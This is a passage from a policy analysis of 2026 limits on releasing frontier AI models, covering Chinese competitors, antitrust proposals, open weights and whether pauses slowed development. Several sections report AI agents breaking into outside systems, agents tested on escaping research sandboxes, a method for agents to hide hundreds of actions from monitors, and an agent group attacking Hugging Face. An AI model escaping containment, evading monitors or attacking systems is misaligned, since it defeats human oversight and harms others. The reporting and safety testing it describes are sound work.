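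List prices differ less than that, but still widely. The Dong-A Ilbo gives $0.15 per million input tokens for DeepSeek's cheapest service, $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Manhattan Institute attributes the low Chinese prices to state subsidies and to competition, because any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The bank UBS found that Chinese developers mostly earn gross margins of 20% to 40%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Most are therefore not selling below the cost of running the models, although gross margins would not show a subsidy for research or training.

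#### Did the June order move users to Chinese models?

By Yicai Global's count, Chinese models were already ahead before the 12 June order, which suggests that the order did not cause their lead. By 22 November they had led for 30 weeks in a row, and the first of those weeks ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before the order.

The order might still have sped up the shift to Chinese models. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS, told Yicai Global that foreign companies' interest in Chinese models grew much faster from May to June, but he attributed this to cost. Fortune (2026) reports that in August, Senate Democrats blamed the administration's unclear policy for American companies' growing use of Chinese models, though these would have been far cheaper than American ones even under a clear policy.

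Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* offers more direct evidence. Kilo makes a programming tool, and the Chinese model MiniMax M3 was the third most popular choice among its users on OpenRouter after the shutdown. But Kilo was promoting M3, and without an earlier ranking for comparison, this one does not show that M3 became more popular.

Chinese developers tried to benefit. AI Central reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 within a day of the order, and its founder called limits on frontier models "deeply regrettable". Moonshot released a new programming model at the same time. Both companies must have trained these models before the order, so it could have affected only the timing and marketing of the releases.

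Price also makes a large switch from Fable unlikely. Tunguz found that the six models that handled most of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-August cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable. Someone willing to pay 40 times as much would probably have tried Claude Opus or GPT-5.5 first. OpenRouter could check this by looking at which models Fable's early users chose during the shutdown.

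The order may have hurt Chinese developers too, by cutting them off from answers they could use for distillation. But Fable returned after less than three weeks, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has since accused Moonshot of distilling it to build Kimi K3. Chinese developers also have their own regulators. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan says companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while officials worked out their first approvals. The process is now closer to registration and mostly concerns political content. If Beijing also began limiting models good at hacking, American developers would lose less ground by waiting.

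### Foreign customers and governments

Foreign customers learned in June that the US government could cut off their access to an American model overnight. Their governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners with early access to new models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If they cannot, their defenders will start using new models later than American defenders.

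Most of the alternatives are still plans or began before June. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will promote Chinese AI abroad. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so the order did not prompt it. Joining does not commit a country to buying a Chinese model. Xiong told Yicai Global that some of the world's leading technology companies were considering Chinese open-source models for their work, which is not a commitment either.

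Some countries have gone further and built products on Chinese weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, uses DeepSeek V3 and launched in March, before the order. Abeja's model, also Japanese and government-funded, uses Alibaba's Qwen, as does Singapore's Sea-Lion. These countries can keep using the weights whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but they still depend on Chinese companies to publish better ones.

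In Europe, people who want a local supplier often look to the French developer Mistral. Nolan's August newsletter discussed whether Mistral could protect Europe's "AI sovereignty", but that doesn't show that customers are buying its models. A signed contract that replaced an American model because of the June order would be much stronger evidence, and none of these examples involves such a contract.

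### Do security rules protect incumbents or help them sell abroad?

In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss slowing down together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust regulator, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

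Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and was discussing the companies' requests rather than the existing federal review. But his reasoning could also apply to release limits, because a large company may welcome an expensive rule if it hurts potential rivals more. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also accused Silicon Valley's incumbents of trying to shape the rules, though his company competes with them.

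The events of 2026 only partly support the capture argument. Anthropic did ask for binding rules, but the government's interventions in June hit Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leaders. Competition also seems healthy, since The Dong-A Ilbo reports that American companies have been cutting prices in response to Chinese competitors. In August, Ferguson himself called the falling cost of building a competitive model a good sign and saw greater antitrust risks in the supply of chips and energy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. The capture argument would be much stronger against a law restricting open weights, because such a law would remove the leaders' cheapest competitors.

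The opposite view is that a review helps American companies sell abroad. A foreign bank cannot easily check a model's security, so it might pay more for one that a competent government has tested. According to the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Attackers were also 12 times as likely to succeed in hijacking agents built on DeepSeek's models. CAISI is an American agency and these models are now old, but a buyer could ask for the same tests on newer ones.

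The current review gives foreign buyers little of this information because its standards are secret. Some buyers may trust a reviewed model less because American officials saw it early and could have it withdrawn. Many developers on OpenRouter have kept choosing cheap Chinese models despite CAISI's warnings. A public certificate would probably matter most to banks, hospitals and governments, for whom a security failure could cost far more than the model.

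### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

In the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose using the leading developers' request for antitrust protection to increase competition. Congress would protect laboratories from antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety or on preventing theft and distillation. In return, a laboratory that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

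American open-weight releases have been irregular, so a startup that builds on one cannot count on a successor. Developers have built 151,448 models on Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as on Meta's models. Among larger open models, 81% of the Chinese ones have a licence that allows almost any use, compared with 29% of the American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls for making safer American open-weight models a national priority so that China does not dominate this market.

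Startups and foreign customers would gain most from the trade, because no order could switch off a copy they already had. Cloud companies would have more models to sell. The laboratories would lose some sales of their older models and might reveal trade secrets.

The three accept that few models would qualify, since a model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish. Evaluators could approve a model that was no more dangerous than the best open model available, but it would then have to attract customers through its price, licence or security.

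The trade also depends on how much the laboratories want the protection. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, and several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities already let companies share cybersecurity information. Just Security reports that company lawyers are more cautious because they find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. If clearer guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department reassured those lawyers, the laboratories would have little reason to accept an obligation to publish their models.

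## Do limits on release slow frontier development itself?

A limit on release does not necessarily slow development, because the developer can still use the model to write code and run experiments. The government's limits in 2026 lasted only weeks, and progress continued at about its earlier rate. However, the available measures could easily miss a small delay. The companies' own pauses in training interfered with research more directly.

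### Research with unreleased models

Developers now rely heavily on their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its staff worked. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown greatly since then.

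A day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a researcher's. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the work that agents cannot do to become the bottleneck, so research probably speeds up much less than the use of agents suggests.

Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic produced these figures by using its own models to rate how much Claude had done.

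*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports an outside estimate from METR that AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, and perhaps as much as three times as fast. The estimate is for an unreleased model newer than the one behind Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic's staff already had a better model than its customers did, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

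Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous work, but thezvi argues that METR's estimate makes this decision hard to defend. If METR's estimate is right, keeping a model from customers while staff use it for research would widen the gap between private and public models.

### How a limit could slow development or speed it up

The effect depends heavily on how long the limit lasts.

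| What the limit changes | A few weeks | A year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue to pay for computing power | Little effect, since developers order chips and data centres far ahead | Could force the developer to train smaller models |
| Feedback from users | The developer learns about some faults later | The developer may misjudge what customers need |
| Foreign employees' access, if the limit covers them | They use older models | Some may leave, and others may not come |
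| Plans for the next model | Little effect | The developer may avoid abilities it might not be allowed to sell |
| Chips that would have served customers | Available for research | Available for research, but the developer may be able to afford fewer new ones |
| Answers that rivals could copy | Rivals wait | Rivals have to do more of their own research |

A short limit on release could speed up development by freeing chips for research. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for customers and half for research, and serving a new model would have taken a tenth of the total. If the government keeps that model off the market, the company can move those chips to research, which then has 20% more computing power. The gain would be smaller if customers used an older model instead, because serving that model also takes chips. Over a year, the lost revenue would probably matter more than the added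 computing power.

Trusted access preserves some of the feedback that a public release would provide, since partners can report faults. But a few hundred organisations will try fewer kinds of task than the general public.

So far, the prospect of restricted sales does not seem to have stopped companies from training models with dangerous skills. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Vetted customers may pay enough to make such a model worthwhile. A complete ban on sales would be a stronger deterrent, but hacking skill comes partly from programming skill, which every developer wants to improve.

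### Foreign researchers

A limit can slow development directly if it covers the developer's own staff. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warns that keeping such a control in place for long would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on, which would threaten the country's lead in AI.

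If a model made every researcher at a company 1.5 times as productive and 30% of them then lost access to it, the company's research output would fall by 10%. It would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days of work over two weeks, or more than five weeks of work over a year. The loss would be smaller if those researchers could fall back on a slightly older model.

The exclusion lasted only 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 for Fable 5. There appears to be no public data on how many researchers lost access or whether anyone left or turned down a job because of it. The order might still influence researchers who are choosing which country to work in.

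### The companies' own pauses

Developers also paused some of their own work in 2026, mostly after their agents broke into outside systems. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Limit | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Customers' access | 18 days from order to withdrawal |
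| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release | 13 days |
| OpenAI's summer pause | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | OpenAI | One reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
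| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The planned October release | Cancelled |

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. An 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September, but Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news agency report, dates the decision to the following Friday. OpenAI probably stopped some of the work on 20 September and announced the wider pause later. The company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

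OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and routes to the internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

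These pauses clearly delayed research. In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the delay is permanent because monitoring uses computing power. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so with a fixed number of chips it can do roughly 17% less of that work.

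But researchers also found ways around the limits. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work with Astra to its more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. OpenAI calculates that the rise made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

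This is the best available evidence that when a limit covers one model, most of the chips go to other research. It covers only one company for one week, and OpenAI measured chip use rather than discoveries. Experiments on a weaker model may also teach researchers less. The broader shutdown of 20 July, which affected the system OpenAI used for training in general, led to a much sharper fall.

A ban on selling a model would disrupt research even less than the August restrictions, because staff could keep using that model too. Cancelling a release also does not have to delay the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

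### The trend in capabilities

If the limits had seriously slowed development, newer models should have improved more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before.

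The trend continued through September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and two of the strongest models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored slightly lower. The record had also plateaued in 2025, rising by less than half a point between April and August before GPT-5 added 2.5 points.

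The index is too imprecise to rule out a small slowdown. At 14 points a year, an 18-day delay would lower the score by 0.7 points, while Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 spans 6.5 points, from 159.3 to 165.8. Even a two-month delay might not show up in the index. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Astra's score is also weak evidence of how the pauses affected development, because the model already existed when OpenAI restricted its use in August, before the pauses. Models released in November are better evidence. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming test FrontierSWE v2, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Progress had evidently not stopped, but nobody knows how good these models would have been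 without the pauses.

All these scores come from models that companies chose to release or let others test. A long ban on release could therefore flatten the trend in public scores while private models kept improving. Outsiders would need access to the unreleased models to distinguish this from a real slowdown in development.

### Is slowing down a cost or the aim?

Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down, whereas most objections to release limits treat slower development as a drawback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors, and that this acceleration could outrun people's ability to control AI. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

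He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Researchers can now study those problems in real systems. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities. He does not want to halt training, and in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

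Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the September proposal. Employees had also voiced concern, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a public warning about the danger of AI.

President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, the greater danger is that China will build the most powerful systems first, and every month of delay helps it do so.

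In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. This is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

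Others think Amodei is asking for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself, and that its safety practices remain inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

A limit on release alone would not slow companies down in the way Amodei wants, but his proposed wait before a developer uses a new model for research would. People who worry about losing the AI race also have less reason to fear a 30-day delay in sales than a 30-day stop in training.

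### Would a US slowdown hand China the lead?

The claim holds only if the limit slows American development, Chinese developers keep their own pace, and the slowdown lasts long enough for them to close the gap. The lead must also bring a real security advantage. The events of 2026 provide little evidence that short limits on release slow American development.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to estimate the gap, comparing some of the strongest Chinese models with the first American model to score at least as high.

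| Chinese model | Released | Score | American model that had reached this level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

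The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have narrowed since late 2025, but the scores are uncertain. The confidence interval for Kimi K3's score alone is consistent with a gap of about three to seven months. The gap is also measured by release dates, so the real American lead is larger if American companies keep better models private for longer than Chinese companies do.

In mid-July, the best American model was about 5 points ahead of Kimi K3. If American development then slowed to 7 points a year, half its usual rate, while Chinese developers continued at 14, the Chinese developers would catch up in about nine months. A complete 30-day stop in American development would reduce the lead by only 1.2 points. A 30-day delay in releasing a finished model would not reduce the lead in development unless it also slowed research.

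Astra's score in September suggests a more comfortable lead. It was almost 10 points above Kimi K3's, and at the same rates China would need about 17 months to close a gap of that size, though a newer Chinese model may already have narrowed it. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. That is plausible for a pause of a few months, but not for one of several years.

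Chinese progress might also slow if American progress did, because there would be less to distil from American models. In the July example, if China's rate fell from 14 to 10 points a year, it would need 21 months to catch up instead of nine. Limits on chip exports could have a similar effect. The size of either effect is uncertain.

The extra year or two that Amodei wants is much longer than the US lead in July, so the United States probably could not slow down that much alone and stay ahead. He accounts for this in his plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to combine the slowdown with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and with better protection against theft and distillation. He also wants governments to coordinate with China where they can check that it complies.

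These aims partly conflict. Alberto quotes China's state-owned *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Beijing has little reason to slow its own developers under a plan meant to keep them behind, unless it too fears losing control of AI.

Giving up a lead of a few months would matter more if models greatly sped up the building of their successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly. But Amodei thinks companies may be unable to control that process, so evidence of such a speedup would suggest both that the race is more important and that trying to win it by speed alone is more dangerous.
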